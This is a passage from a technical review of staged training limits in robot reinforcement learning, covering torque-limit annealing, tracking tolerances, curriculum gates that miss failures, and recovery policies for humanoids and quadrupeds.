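Some staged runs ended with working policies at limits between 40% and 60%, so movements that satisfy such limits exist, but the learner didn't find them when it started at those limits. The strictness of the limits therefore doesn't fully explain the failures at fixed limits. The comparison slightly favors staging, because each staged run stops at whatever limit it can reach, and some stopped above 70%. A stricter test would give both groups the same final limit and count how many runs succeeded.

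Changing the reward worked less well than changing the limits. A penalty on energy had little effect without the schedule. A penalty on fast joint movement either did almost nothing or made training unstable, depending on its weight. Tao and colleagues also changed the weights of both penalties gradually, but the movements did not become clearly slower or steadier.

To slow the character down, they trained another policy to imitate the weakened character's movements at as little as a fifth of the original speed. A policy trained to imitate the full-strength character instead could not get up at low speeds, because a movement that depends on momentum stops working when performed slowly. Tightening the torque limits led the character to a movement that it could slow down.

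### Shrinking each command on the Unitree G1

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, applied tightening to a real robot. Their method, HoST, trained the Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kg and has 23 active joints. HoST limits how far each command can move a joint, which indirectly limits torque.

Fifty times a second, the policy outputs a number $a$ between −1 and 1 for each joint. The joint's target angle is its current angle plus $\beta a$, in radians, and a low-level controller produces the torque

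$$\tau = K_p\,\beta a - K_d\,\dot p$$

at the moment the policy issues the command. $K_p$ is the controller's stiffness, $K_d$ its damping and $\dot p$ the joint's speed. The hip has a stiffness of 150, so with $\beta = 1$ a full command to a stationary hip calls for 150 N·m, well above the 83 N·m that He and colleagues give as the limit of the G1's leg motors. With $\beta = 0.25$ it calls for 37.5 N·m. Smaller steps also keep the joints from moving as fast.

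HoST starts with $\beta = 1$ and an upward force of 200 N on the robot's body, about 58% of its weight. The force acts only when the trunk is nearly vertical, so the robot still has to sit up by itself. Whenever the robot's head is at the target height at the end of an episode, the force falls by 20 N and $\beta$ by 0.02. The force reaches zero after ten such reductions, when $\beta$ is still 0.8. Another 28 reductions lower $\beta$ to its minimum of 0.25. The robot therefore loses its support early and spends most of the schedule learning to stand with smaller commands. The policy receives $\beta$ as an input, so its actions can depend on the current strength of its commands.

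Huang and colleagues tested the schedule by removing it, either leaving $\beta$ at 1 throughout or setting it to 0.25 from the start. They ran 1,250 simulated episodes on each of four surfaces: flat ground, a raised platform, a wall to lean against and a slope. The roughness measure in the table adds up abrupt changes in joint movement, so lower is better.

| Surface | Success, $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 | Success, $\beta$ fixed at 0.25 | Roughness, $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 | Roughness, $\beta$ fixed at 0.25 |
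|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 99.5% | 99.8% | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Platform | 99.8% | 99.8% | 3.39 | 3.17 |
| Wall | 94.2% | 84.6% | 4.66 | 4.23 |
| Slope | 98.5% | 98.0% | 5.31 | 4.67 |

Without the tight final bound ($\beta$ left at 1), the robot could still stand up but moved violently, with a roughness of 9.52 on the ground and 11.65 on the platform.

The benefit of reaching that bound gradually is much smaller. A robot with the tight bound from the start succeeded just as often on three of the four surfaces and moved slightly more smoothly. At the wall, staging raised success by about 10 percentage points. The robot with the fixed bound also used about 16% more energy on the ground and 36% more on the platform. Huang and colleagues describe its movements as less natural and attribute this to restricted exploration.

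This seems to contradict Tao and colleagues, whose character rarely learned to stand under strict limits. The assisting force probably explains the difference. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the robot failed on every surface except the platform, which already supports its trunk. The fixed-bound version appears to have kept the force, since it changed only the bound. The force already helped the robot discover how to stand, so loose limits helped less. A designer who can apply such a force in simulation may be able to impose strict action limits from the beginning.

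With HoST, the real G1 stood up in all 20 trials, five in each of four settings. Without a training term that discourages abrupt changes in the policy's output, it succeeded in 11, and in none of the five on the slope. Huang and colleagues did not try a fixed bound on the real robot. The robot also stood up in two of three trials with a 12 kg load, twice the mass of its trunk.

The later ReLoco paper compared HoST with its own policy in simulation, starting from random fallen poses. HoST succeeded 99.9% of the time, and ReLoco's policy, which also has to walk and run, succeeded 98.3% of the time. Like HoST, ReLoco uses an assisting force early in training.

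### Discovering a movement, then relearning it within limits

HumanUP, by He and colleagues, trains the G1 in two stages, each with its own policy. A *discovery policy* first finds some way of getting up under weak penalties. The second policy, the one that runs on the robot, then learns to reproduce the movement slowly under strong penalties. Like HoST, HumanUP uses 23 of the G1's 29 joints, and it has separate policies for getting up from the back and for rolling over from the front.

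The discovery policy always starts in roughly the same pose, on flat ground, with a simplified model of the robot's shape for calculating collisions. It learns to get up with a jump that takes less than a second. He et al. then stretch the recorded movement to eight seconds and train the second policy to track it, using the full collision model, random starting poses and uneven ground.

The torque and joint limits themselves stay the same in both stages. What changes is the penalty for exceeding them and for moving violently:

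| Penalty | Discovery stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding a torque limit | 0.1 | 5 |
| Exceeding a joint-angle limit | 5 | 5 |
| Joint speed | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Torque used | 0.0000006 | 0.003 |

The final stage has separate, much lower torque penalties for the ankles and upper body. Exceeding joint-angle limits carries a heavy penalty from the start, so the discovery policy is freer to apply high torque than to bend its joints too far.

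He and colleagues measure safety with a score between 0 and 1. For torque, with their settings, it is

$$S = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m + f)$$

where $m$ is the average torque as a fraction of the motor's limit and $f$ is the share of readings above 80% of the limit. A similar score covers joint angles. The table shows results for getting up from the back, using 10,000 simulated starting poses that the policies had not trained on. *Jitter* measures how abruptly the policy's commands change.

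| Method | Success | Jitter | Energy | Torque safety | Joint safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanUP | 95.3% | 0.56 | 92 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Discovery stage only | 24.8% | 13.70 | 1,311 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Method of Tao and colleagues | 92.6% | 5.39 | 650 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Single stage, all penalties | Failed | – | – | – | – |

Omitting the final stage leaves a policy that moves violently and uses 14 times as much energy. Its torque score of 0.57 means that $m$ and $f$ add up to 0.86, compared with 0.14 for HumanUP. Since every reading above 80% also raises the average, at most about 8% of HumanUP's readings can exceed that level. The discovery policy also has a low success rate, but that comparison is less fair because the policy was trained from only one pose and with a simpler collision model.

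The single-stage version failed to learn the task. He and colleagues attribute this to the strict penalties, and the results of Tao and colleagues with fixed torque limits make that plausible. But the single-stage policy also faced random poses and the full collision model from the start, and had no movement from an earlier stage to imitate, any of which could have contributed. Training in one stage with strict penalties but a single starting pose and the simple collision model would show whether the penalties alone can prevent learning.

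The method of Tao and colleagues shows that lower torque limits alone don't make a movement safe for hardware. In simulation, it got the G1 up almost as often as HumanUP did, and from the front it succeeded more often, 99.0% of the time against 92.1%. But the robot's joints shook and it kept jumping after standing up, so He and colleagues judged the policy unfit for the real robot. A torque limit caps how hard a motor pushes, but the motor can still reverse direction many times a second. HumanUP penalizes such rapid changes directly.

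HumanUP's second policy learns the movement from scratch, so no existing policy has to adapt to suddenly stricter limits. The recorded movement guides it in detail at every step, but may be impossible within those limits. He and colleagues did not run into this problem, but their result was sensitive to how much they slowed the movement down. Slowing it fourfold led to high torques and joint speeds, and with a tenfold slowdown training did not converge.

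With HumanUP, the real G1 got up from its back in 78.3% of attempts across six surfaces, including muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. With the manufacturer's controller, which replays a hand-designed movement, it succeeded in 41.7%. Getting up took about 6 seconds with HumanUP and about 11 with the manufacturer's controller. HumanUP also kept the arm motors cooler by relying more on the legs, whose motors are more than three times as strong. It rolled the robot over from its front in 98.3% of attempts.

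Simulation results did not always predict performance in these tests. A version that kept the simplified collision model throughout got up in 94% of simulated trials, with a torque safety score of 0.92, but the real robot failed all five attempts on flat ground. Its limits and penalties were the same as HumanUP's, so the error lay in how the simplified model represented contact between the body and the floor.

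### Starting far above the hardware's limits

Tao and colleagues started their torque limits at human strength. Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, started theirs at ten times what the real motors allow. They trained one policy for the Unitree H1-2, a larger humanoid than the G1, to resist pushes, fall without damage and get up again.

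Training has three phases:

1. **Exploration.** With ten times the normal torque, the policy can discover many ways of getting up, including pushing off the ground with its hands.
2. **Harder conditions.** The simulator gradually adds pushes, new starting poses and random variation in mass and friction. Once the robot is standing, a large push knocks it over so that it has to practise the whole sequence.
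3. **Hardware constraint annealing.** The torque limits fall gradually to the real values, and the permitted joint range shrinks to 0.9 times the real one.

The final torque limits thus match the hardware, while the joint limits stay slightly conservative. Poddar and colleagues do not say how quickly the limits fall or whether the policy must pass a test first. If each reduction were 5%, as in Tao and colleagues' schedule, going from ten times the limit to the limit itself would take 45 reductions. A robot with ten times its normal strength can get up in ways that are impossible at normal strength, so the policy may have to abandon its first solution during annealing.

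The finished policy recovered in 93.4% of 10,000 simulated trials, taking 5 seconds on average. In most failures, the robot got stuck in a position from which it could not rise before time ran out. The real H1-2 stood up in all ten trials, which started from lying, sitting, kneeling and crouching positions. In three of them, its joints then began to oscillate rapidly, and the operators stepped in as a precaution. This happened even though the policy had met the torque limits in simulation, and Poddar and colleagues suspect that the simulator models the joints' damping inaccurately.

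The ablation does not show what the annealing contributed, because it removed the staged training together with a reward and a set of inputs that provide information about balance during training. The reward is for keeping the robot's *capture point*, the place where it would have to step to stop itself from falling, within the area its feet cover. The inputs are the capture point and the body's momentum and centre of mass, which go to the network that predicts future reward. Without all of these, the robot never left the ground, and every episode ended because it had stayed low for too long, compared with 6.7% of episodes for the full method.

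Poddar and colleagues conclude that the balance information is critical, but the reduced policy also had to learn without the early period of extra torque. Given the earlier results, that alone might have stopped it from standing up. They acknowledge that they removed everything at once and leave separate tests to future work.

*HiFAR*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, also loosens the hardware limits at first and adds joints in stages. It trains the Booster T1, a 1.18 m humanoid with 23 joints. In the first stage, the simulated robot falls only onto its front or back, and the policy controls only the joints that swing its limbs forwards and backwards. The simulated robot also has a wider range of motion and more torque than the real one. In the second stage, the policy also controls the joints that move the legs sideways, starts from more varied falls and is subject to realistic limits on angle,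 torque and speed. To add joints without erasing what the policy has learned, *HiFAR* extends the policy's neural network with new connections whose weights start at zero, so the new joints do nothing at first and the rest of the policy behaves as before.

The real T1 got up in all 40 trials, averaging 2.7 seconds in the 20 from its back and 2.9 seconds in the 20 from its front. That is about half of HumanUP's 6 seconds, although the T1 is a smaller robot. Chen and colleagues argue that copying a slowed-down movement limits how quickly HumanUP can recover. If they are right, HumanUP is more cautious than it needs to be, since a fast movement can also be safe if the policy learns it within realistic limits.

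Chen and colleagues also measured how much torque the finished policy needs. In simulation, they lowered the torque limits to imitate worn motors and ran ten trials per condition. At 85% of the normal limits, the robot always got up. At 75%, it always got up from its front but only 60% of the time from its back. Imposing the 75% limit on this policy for safety would therefore cause many failures from the back. There might be fewer failures if the policy had trained under that limit, as the character of Tao and colleagues did.

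Chen and colleagues did not test the staging separately. The policy also practised from six intermediate poses taken from hand-designed get-up movements, which helps with discovery much as HoST's assisting force does. Its learning curve rose in steps as the robot mastered successive poses. The policy might have learned to get up with those poses even if the limits had been realistic from the start.

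### Relaxing a torque clip to catch objects

A simulator can enforce a torque limit by *clipping*, or reducing any larger torque to the maximum. In *Catch It All!*, Shukla, Fay and colleagues (2026) relaxed a limit enforced this way during training instead of tightening it. They trained a seated Unitree G1 to catch thrown objects with one arm and a 20-joint hand, using a single camera mounted above the robot. Some of the arm's wrist motors can deliver only 5 N·m.

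If torques are clipped at the motors' normal limits throughout training, the policy can learn commands that call for too much torque on the real robot. Suppose the policy commands a fast movement for which the low-level controller calculates a wrist torque of 9 N·m. The simulator clips this to 5 N·m, the arm moves acceptably, and the policy learns to give such commands. The interface that Shukla and colleagues use to control the real G1 does not limit torque, so the same command would call for the full 9 N·m. The robot could then move differently from the simulation and might damage itself.

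Shukla and colleagues therefore start with the clip at the normal limits and gradually raise it to twice those limits. Over the same period, they multiply a set of arm and hand penalties by a factor that rises from 1 to 20. One of these penalties applies to torque above 95% of a motor's normal limit, so for the wrist it starts above 4.75 N·m. The table shows how the 9 N·m command is treated during training, assuming that this penalty is based on the torque after clipping and is multiplied by the rising factor.

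| Point in training | Clip | Torque delivered | Excess over 4.75 N·m | Penalty weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 N·m | 5 N·m | 0.25 N·m | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| End | 10 N·m | 9 N·m | 4.25 N·m | 2 | 8.5 |

The penalty for the same command grows by a factor of 340. The looser clip multiplies it by 17, because the simulator no longer cuts off most of the excess, and the rising weight multiplies it by 20. Although the clip relaxes, the policy is penalized more and more for exceeding the motors' real limits, so the schedule resembles the tightening used for getting up. It also resembles Turchetta and colleagues' training wheels, since the clip protects the learner at first but will not be there after training.

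Relaxing the limits also suits catching because the arm can reach many thrown objects within its normal torque limits, so it doesn't need extra strength at the start. The hard part is timing the grasp. Shukla and colleagues say that starting at the normal limits helps the policy explore. Overhand catches were harder to discover, so for these they first aimed the throws at a point close to the hand and widened the range later.

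To test the clip schedule, they trained policies without it but kept the rising penalties and the easier early throws. They then compared success rates in the training simulator and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator not used in training. Clipping was off in all these tests, as it is on the real robot.

| Catch | Clip schedule | Training simulator | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underhand | Yes | 79.5% | 81.6% |
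| Underhand | No | 75.2% | 43.8% |
| Overhand | Yes | 60.0% | 22.1% |
| Overhand | No | 51.4% | 8.8% |

The schedule helped modestly in the familiar simulator and much more in the unfamiliar one. It also reduced the joints' mechanical power, clearly for underhand catches and slightly for overhand ones. Shukla and colleagues treat this as evidence of safer movement, but power is only an indirect measure of safety, because a joint that pushes hard without moving uses no mechanical power. The share of time each motor spends above its torque limit would be a more direct measure.

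The comparison also does not show whether the clip needed to start tight. Policies trained under the schedule finish with a clip at twice the normal limits, which is closer to the test conditions than a clip at the normal limits. Part of their advantage may come from having practised with a looser clip. Shukla and colleagues did not include a run with the clip at twice the limits from the beginning, which would separate the two explanations, and they did not test the rising penalties separately. Their error margins reflect variation between simulated throws, so they do not show how much the results would change if the policies were trained again.

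The policies in the table receive the object's exact position, which a real robot does not have. For each of them, Shukla and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate it using noisy camera data, with clipping and all the schedules switched off. On the real G1, these second policies caught 38.9% of underhand throws and 36.1% of overhand throws, in tests where nine unfamiliar objects were each thrown four times each way. An expert operating a robot by remote control caught 3 of 44 throws. The real-robot tests did not include a policy that imitated one trained without the clip schedule, so the evidence that the schedule makes catching safer or more reliable comes entirely from simulation.

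## Tightening tracking tolerances on humanoids, and deciding when to move on

HumanUP's second policy learned to get up by copying a recording of an earlier movement. Researchers teach humanoids to kick, jump and flip in much the same way, but the recording usually comes from a person. A *tracking tolerance* limits how far the robot may stray from the recording during training, and many projects change it in stages. A person or a rule has to decide when the policy is ready for the next stage, and a badly designed rule can advance a policy that has not learned the movement at all.

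### Imitating a reference motion

Motion tracking starts with a *reference motion*, which specifies the robot's joint angles and body position at each moment. Engineers usually take it from motion capture or video and adapt it to the robot's proportions. The closer the robot stays to the reference, the more reward the policy earns. If the robot strays beyond the tolerance, the episode ends. The next one often starts at a random point in the motion, so the policy can practise landing a jump before it has learned to take off.

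Ending episodes early can make a large difference. Marew, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *A Biomechanics-Inspired Approach to Soccer Kicking for Humanoid Robots*, trained a simulated humanoid with 25 DoF to copy a human kick. When episodes ended as soon as any part of the body was more than 30 cm from its reference position, the policy's average position error was 9 cm. Without this limit, the error was 60 cm and the robot never learned the kick.

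A tracking tolerance is a bound on states that is mainly meant to keep the motion accurate. It improves safety only indirectly, because a robot close to a well-balanced reference has probably not fallen. A humanoid copying a backflip, for example, has to be upside down in mid-air to stay within its tolerance. Standing still would be safer but would exceed the tolerance.

The tolerance also doesn't keep the robot within its motors' limits. Marew and colleagues point out that a robot can follow a reference faithfully and still need more torque than its motors can supply. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) therefore penalize violations of torque, joint-angle and joint-speed limits separately. A tighter tolerance can also make a robot less stable. *HuMI* (2026) reports this for a humanoid that manipulates objects, whose whole-body coordination worsened when the tolerance on its hands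 was tightened.

### Tightening, then relaxing again

*ASAP* trains a G1 with 23 controlled joints to jump and perform other athletic movements, starting with a tolerance of 1.5 m and gradually tightening it to 0.3 m. A policy that tries to jump fails often at first, and may learn to stay on the ground to avoid the penalties for bad landings. The loose initial tolerance lets it learn to balance before it has to track the motion precisely. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) uses the same approach and also starts at 1.5 m. Marew and colleagues lowered their tolerance from 30 cm to 10 cm in stages over a billion simulation steps, but they compared using a tolerance with using none, so their results do not isolate the effect of tightening.

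Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KungfuBot*, tighten the reward instead of the rule for ending episodes. Their tracking reward is $\exp(-x/\sigma)$, where $x$ is the error and $\sigma$ sets how much error the reward tolerates. The update rule is

$$\sigma \leftarrow \min(\sigma, \hat{x})$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a running average of the error. If $\sigma$ is 1, halving an error of 0.1 raises the reward only from 0.90 to 0.95. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the same improvement raises it from 0.37 to 0.61. The reward is most sensitive to small changes in error when $\sigma$ equals the error, which is why the rule makes $\sigma$ follow the policy. Like the budgets of Kim and colleagues, $\sigma$ has no gate, but unlike them it can never loosen again.

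*KungfuAthleteBot* (Lei, Cao et al., 2026) uses three stages to teach martial arts to a 29-DoF G1 from video. The paper presents this schedule as standard practice rather than a contribution. Video shows the body's motion but not the torques that produce it, so the robot may be unable to reproduce parts of the reference.

Stage I allows large deviations so that the policy can find its own way to produce the movement. Stage II tightens most of the tolerances and adds penalties for sliding feet and hard motor braking. Stage III relaxes most of the tolerances again, strengthens the random pushes, lowers the range of friction, and varies mass and gravity more widely. In the table, the *anchor* is the body part, usually the torso, that represents the robot's overall position. An episode normally ends as soon as the robot exceeds any of these tolerances.

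| Difference from the reference | Stage I | Stage II | Stage III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor height | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Anchor tilt, first measure | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anchor tilt, second measure | No limit | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Ankle height | 1.25 m | 1.0 m | 1.25 m |
| Wrist height | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Angle of any joint | 90° | 22.5° | 30° |

The first tilt measure compares the direction of gravity in the robot's anchor frame with its direction in the reference's anchor frame. If the reference is upright, a difference of 0.6 corresponds to a lean of about 66 degrees. That is more than twice the 29-degree pitch limit Mestres and colleagues set for walking, so even the later stages are a loose safeguard against falling.

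The relaxation in Stage III follows a precedent in *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which multiplied its tolerances by 1.5 in the last phase of training, raising the permitted height error from 0.25 m to 0.375 m. The original tolerances would have ended episodes in states from which the robot could still recover, so the policy would never have learned to recover from them.

To test the schedule, Lei and colleagues trained a policy on a 360-degree side flip with the Stage II tolerances and rewards from the start. Its reward stalled at 7.8, while the staged version finished at 54.6. The strict tolerances ended episodes before the policy had explored enough to learn the movement.

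The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the staged version's final reward presumably comes from Stage III, where the tolerances are looser and the extra penalties of Stage II no longer apply. The comparison also covers only one movement. Training with the Stage III tolerances from the start would show whether staging was necessary or whether the Stage II tolerances were too strict for this flip.

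The same project also gives a fallen robot time to get back within its tolerances. A fallen robot is already far from its reference, so an episode that starts on the floor would otherwise end after one step. Lei and colleagues therefore end an episode during recovery only after the robot has been outside the tolerances for 150 consecutive steps, or 3 seconds. The finished policy gets up in about 0.7 seconds and resumes the movement, but they caution that getting up so aggressively increases motor wear and the risk to people nearby.

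Starting with a strict limit and loosening it can also work. In *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum*, Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen (2019) trained a 7-DoF biped, a 24-DoF biped and a 30-DoF wolf to walk in simulation. They ended an episode if the reward for a single step, which lies between 0 and 1, fell below a threshold. They lowered this threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 during training.

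They compared this schedule with fixed thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and with no threshold, using five runs each. The schedule earned the most reward on both two-legged characters and did about as well as the fixed threshold of 0.75 on the wolf. One of the fixed thresholds equals the schedule's final value, so comparing those two isolates the benefit of starting with a stricter threshold.

The source of the reference motion may explain why opposite orders worked. Babadi and colleagues generated theirs in a physics simulator, so the characters could perform it, and a strict start kept training close to a workable gait. A robot may be unable to perform parts of a reference taken from video, in which case its policy needs room to deviate. Neither project tried the other's order, so this explanation is untested.

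### How an average hides a failure

A performance-driven schedule needs a measure of whether the policy has learned the current stage. *CLOT* (2026) changes its training settings, including the distance at which an episode ends, only while the robot completes more than a set share of the motion. Average tracking error is another common choice. *Stubborn* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if the robot lasts the full episode with a time-averaged error below 0.06, and uses these results to decide which parts of a motion need less practice.

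Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, shows how a gate based on such an average can pass a policy that fails badly. Suppose the gate calculates

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}|\,T}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |e_j(t)|$$

and passes the policy if $\bar{e} < \tau$.

- $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of tracked joints and $|\mathcal{J}|$ is the number of them.
- $T$ is the number of time steps in the motion.
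- $e_j(t)$ is the difference between joint $j$'s angle and its reference angle at step $t$.
- $\tau$ is the gate's threshold.

Now suppose a single joint is off by $e^*$ for a share $\rho$ of the motion, while no other error exceeds $\epsilon$. The average is then at most $\rho e^*/|\mathcal{J}| + \epsilon$, so the gate passes every such policy with

$$e^* < \frac{|\mathcal{J}|\,(\tau - \epsilon)}{\rho}$$

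The permitted miss grows in proportion to the number of joints. The table gives it for robots with 12 and 29 joints, assuming the miss lasts for 30% of the motion ($\rho = 0.3$) and the other errors are at most 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees).

| Gate threshold $\tau$ | Miss that passes, 12 joints | Miss that passes, 29 joints |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 rad | 8 rad (458°) | 19.3 rad (1,108°) |
| 0.10 rad | 2 rad (115°) | 4.8 rad (277°) |
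| 0.06 rad | 0.4 rad (23°) | 0.97 rad (55°) |

The 0.25-radian threshold Bora used is too loose to reject any miss that a real joint could make. Even at 0.06 radians, barely above the ordinary error, one joint of the larger robot can be 55 degrees off and still pass. To catch a miss of 1 radian, the threshold can be at most 0.025 radians above the ordinary error with 12 joints, and 0.010 radians above it with 29. Brief misses are harder to detect, and every figure in the table triples if the miss lasts for 10% of the motion instead of 30%.

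In practice, a large error in one joint often unbalances the robot and causes errors elsewhere, which raises the average. The gate is most misleading when the robot can skip the difficult part of a movement and stay stable.

That happened when Bora trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall with 11 joints under the policy's control, to lift one leg. Each time the policy passed the gate, the reference movement became larger, but the robot was keeping both feet on the ground. The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), while the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. Checking for falls did not help, because a robot with both feet down was in no danger of falling.

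The loose threshold was part of the problem, since 0.25 radians was about four times the measured average. A threshold of 0.05 would have rejected this policy. However, if the gate averaged error over ten joints and the miss lasted for 30% of the motion, the hip added only about 0.03 radians to the average. A policy that tracked the hip perfectly but made the same errors elsewhere would therefore have averaged 0.03 to 0.04, leaving little room for a threshold between success and failure.

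### Gates that detect the failure

Bora recommends using the *peak error*, which is the largest error of any joint that the movement uses, at any time:

$$e_\infty = \max_t\ \max_{j \in \mathcal{J}_{\text{act}}} |e_j(t)|$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{act}}$ is the set of joints the movement uses. The leg-lifting policy would have a peak error of at least 1.03 radians however many other joints the robot had. Similar tests are already common for ending episodes. *BeyondMimic* (2025) ends one if any hand or foot is too far from its reference height, and *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) applies a fixed limit of 0.25 m to the worst height error among the pelvis, ankles and wrists.

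Bora's gate averages the peak error over episodes, which can still hide rare failures. If the error peaks at 1 radian in one episode out of 20 and at 0.1 radians in the others, the average peak is only 0.145 radians. Tao and colleagues avoid this by testing the worst of ten falls before they lower torque limits. Peak error can also be too sensitive, because a brief spike in one joint may fail an otherwise good policy, and more joints mean more chances for a spike.

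The choice of threshold affects all of these measures. *Athena-WBC* (2026) plots success rates against the permitted tracking error, and policies with almost identical success rates under loose tolerances differ clearly under stricter ones. The policy with the highest success rate at the default tolerance was not the most accurate overall. Checking several tolerances would help a designer judge whether a policy is ready for a stricter stage.

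Bora also recommends checking the physical outcome. For the leg lift, the foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the lift and reach a minimum height. HoST similarly tests whether the robot's head has reached standing height.

Outcome tests can be misleading if they include the random exploration noise that the policy adds to its commands. During training, Bora's measure of foot height was 61% to 69% of its target, but without the noise the policy did not lift the foot at all. The noise was tipping the foot onto its toe while the foot still carried about 360 newtons. Testing the policy without noise, and counting height only when the foot is off the ground, removes this error.

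A gate should also be possible to pass. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lift. When the simulator played the reference motion directly, the foot was in the air for about 30% of the time at half size and 59% at full size, so the requirement was achievable at full size but perhaps not at half size. Playing the reference once at each level and setting the threshold no higher than the result ensures that at least one policy can pass.

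The last check is how often the gate blocks an increase. Bora's original gate allowed seven increases, one every 41 to 44 updates, when the fastest possible rate was about one every 42. It never blocked one, so it worked like a fixed schedule and gave no information about whether the policy was competent. A policy that is ready every time will also never be blocked, so the absence of blocks is a reason to inspect the policy's movements before trusting the gate.

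A better gate would have detected the failed leg lift but could not have fixed it. In the reference pose, the centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so the robot could not balance. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting states and exploration, and none made the robot stand on one leg. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass almost over the supporting foot. When the simulator played this corrected reference directly, the raised foot stayed clear of the ground throughout the movement.

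All of these measurements come from one project with one simulated robot and one seed. Bora also did not train otherwise identical policies with the average and peak gates, so we don't know how much the recommended gate improves the final policy. The formula for the permitted miss is arithmetic and applies to any robot. The leg lift shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

### Saving the current limit with the policy

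Engineers often stop training and resume it later from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy and the state of the learning algorithm. In Bora's project, the checkpoint did not include the level that the curriculum had reached. When the next stage of training began, the target walking speed fell from 1.7 m/s to 1.0 m/s and did not rise again for 2,000 updates. The terrain level also fell, from 5.6 to 3.5. The policy was then training on easier tasks, which did not maintain the skills it had learned only at the higher levels.

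The same mistake could undo the tightening of a staged safety limit. If Poddar and colleagues resumed training without the saved torque limit, their robot could start again with ten times its real strength. An adaptive cost budget like that of Tzannetos and colleagues would recover sooner, because the algorithm recalculates it from recent rollouts. Bora's solution is to save the curriculum level in the checkpoint and compare policies from different stages on one fixed set of test conditions.

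## Growing the region in which the learner keeps control: SafeExplorer

Ending an episode when the robot strays too far works in simulation, but a real robot would keep falling. SafeExplorer (Daneshmand et al., July 2026) uses a recovery policy to prevent the fall, and relaxes the constraint on the learner by enlarging the safe region throughout training.

### Recovery policies on earlier robots

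A recovery policy needs a rule for when to take over. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learned this rule from data. They trained a network called a *safety critic* to estimate the risk of a violation if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the state already violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes distant violations count for less. The learner proposes an action at every step, and the recovery policy acts instead if the estimated risk is above a threshold. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, a collision certain to happen in 20 steps gives a risk of 0.12, so the learner keeps control. The recovery policy takes over when the collision is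 11 steps away.

The recovery policy learns to choose actions that minimise this risk. The policy and the safety critic first train on recorded violations, so the learner has to cause fewer of its own. In six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, Recovery RL traded violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a real surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times more efficient.

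*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to four-legged robots with 12 joints, which, unlike the earlier robots, had to keep their balance. The learner chose settings such as step frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller turned these into motor torques. The recovery policy took over when the body's height, tilt, sideways speed or roll rate crossed a fixed threshold. It handed control back once a simple model of the robot's dynamics predicted that the learner would stay within the thresholds for the next 10 time steps, or 0.16 seconds.

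Yang and colleagues measured the downside of a stricter safe region by lowering two of the thresholds. They kept the thresholds constant within each run as the simulated robot learned to walk with its left and right feet close together.

| Threshold for sideways speed (m/s) and roll rate (rad/s) | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
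| 0.375 | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| 0.25 | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

The strictest region reduced reward by 57% but falls by only 18%, which is well within the variation between runs. Waiting longer before handing control back worked much better. Using the model to check 20 steps ahead instead of none reduced falls from 551 to 204, while reward dropped by only about 6%.

They also trained a real Unitree A1 quadruped this way, with a hand-designed recovery controller tuned in simulation. The robot practised an energy-saving gait for 45 minutes and the narrow walk for 29 minutes without falling. In 28 minutes of balancing on two legs, it fell fewer than five times. The recovery controller's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost zero for the energy-saving gait, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for balancing on two legs.

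### Learning from actions the learner did not choose

Rescues complicate training because PPO is designed for data in which the learner chose every action. Suppose a quadruped stumbles and the recovery policy spreads its legs to steady it. If the computer records this action as the learner's, PPO will adjust the probability of an action that the learner might almost never choose. The update then has a *bias*, an error that does not average out with more data.

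Thananjeyan and colleagues instead recorded the action that the learner proposed, even though the robot never carried it out. They reasoned that the learner might otherwise keep proposing the same unsafe action, because its data would never link that proposal to the result. This makes the recovery policy part of the environment, in which a dangerous proposal leads to a rescue. Yang and colleagues did the same but also subtracted 1 from the reward at each recovery step to discourage the learner from relying on rescues.

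Daneshmand and colleagues accept this approach for Recovery RL's original learning algorithm, which reuses old experience to estimate the value of each action. They argue that it biases PPO, but this may overstate the problem. In SafeExplorer, only the robot's state determines whether the recovery policy acts, so the learner's proposals during a rescue don't affect what happens next. Any credit or blame PPO assigns to them is random and should average out.

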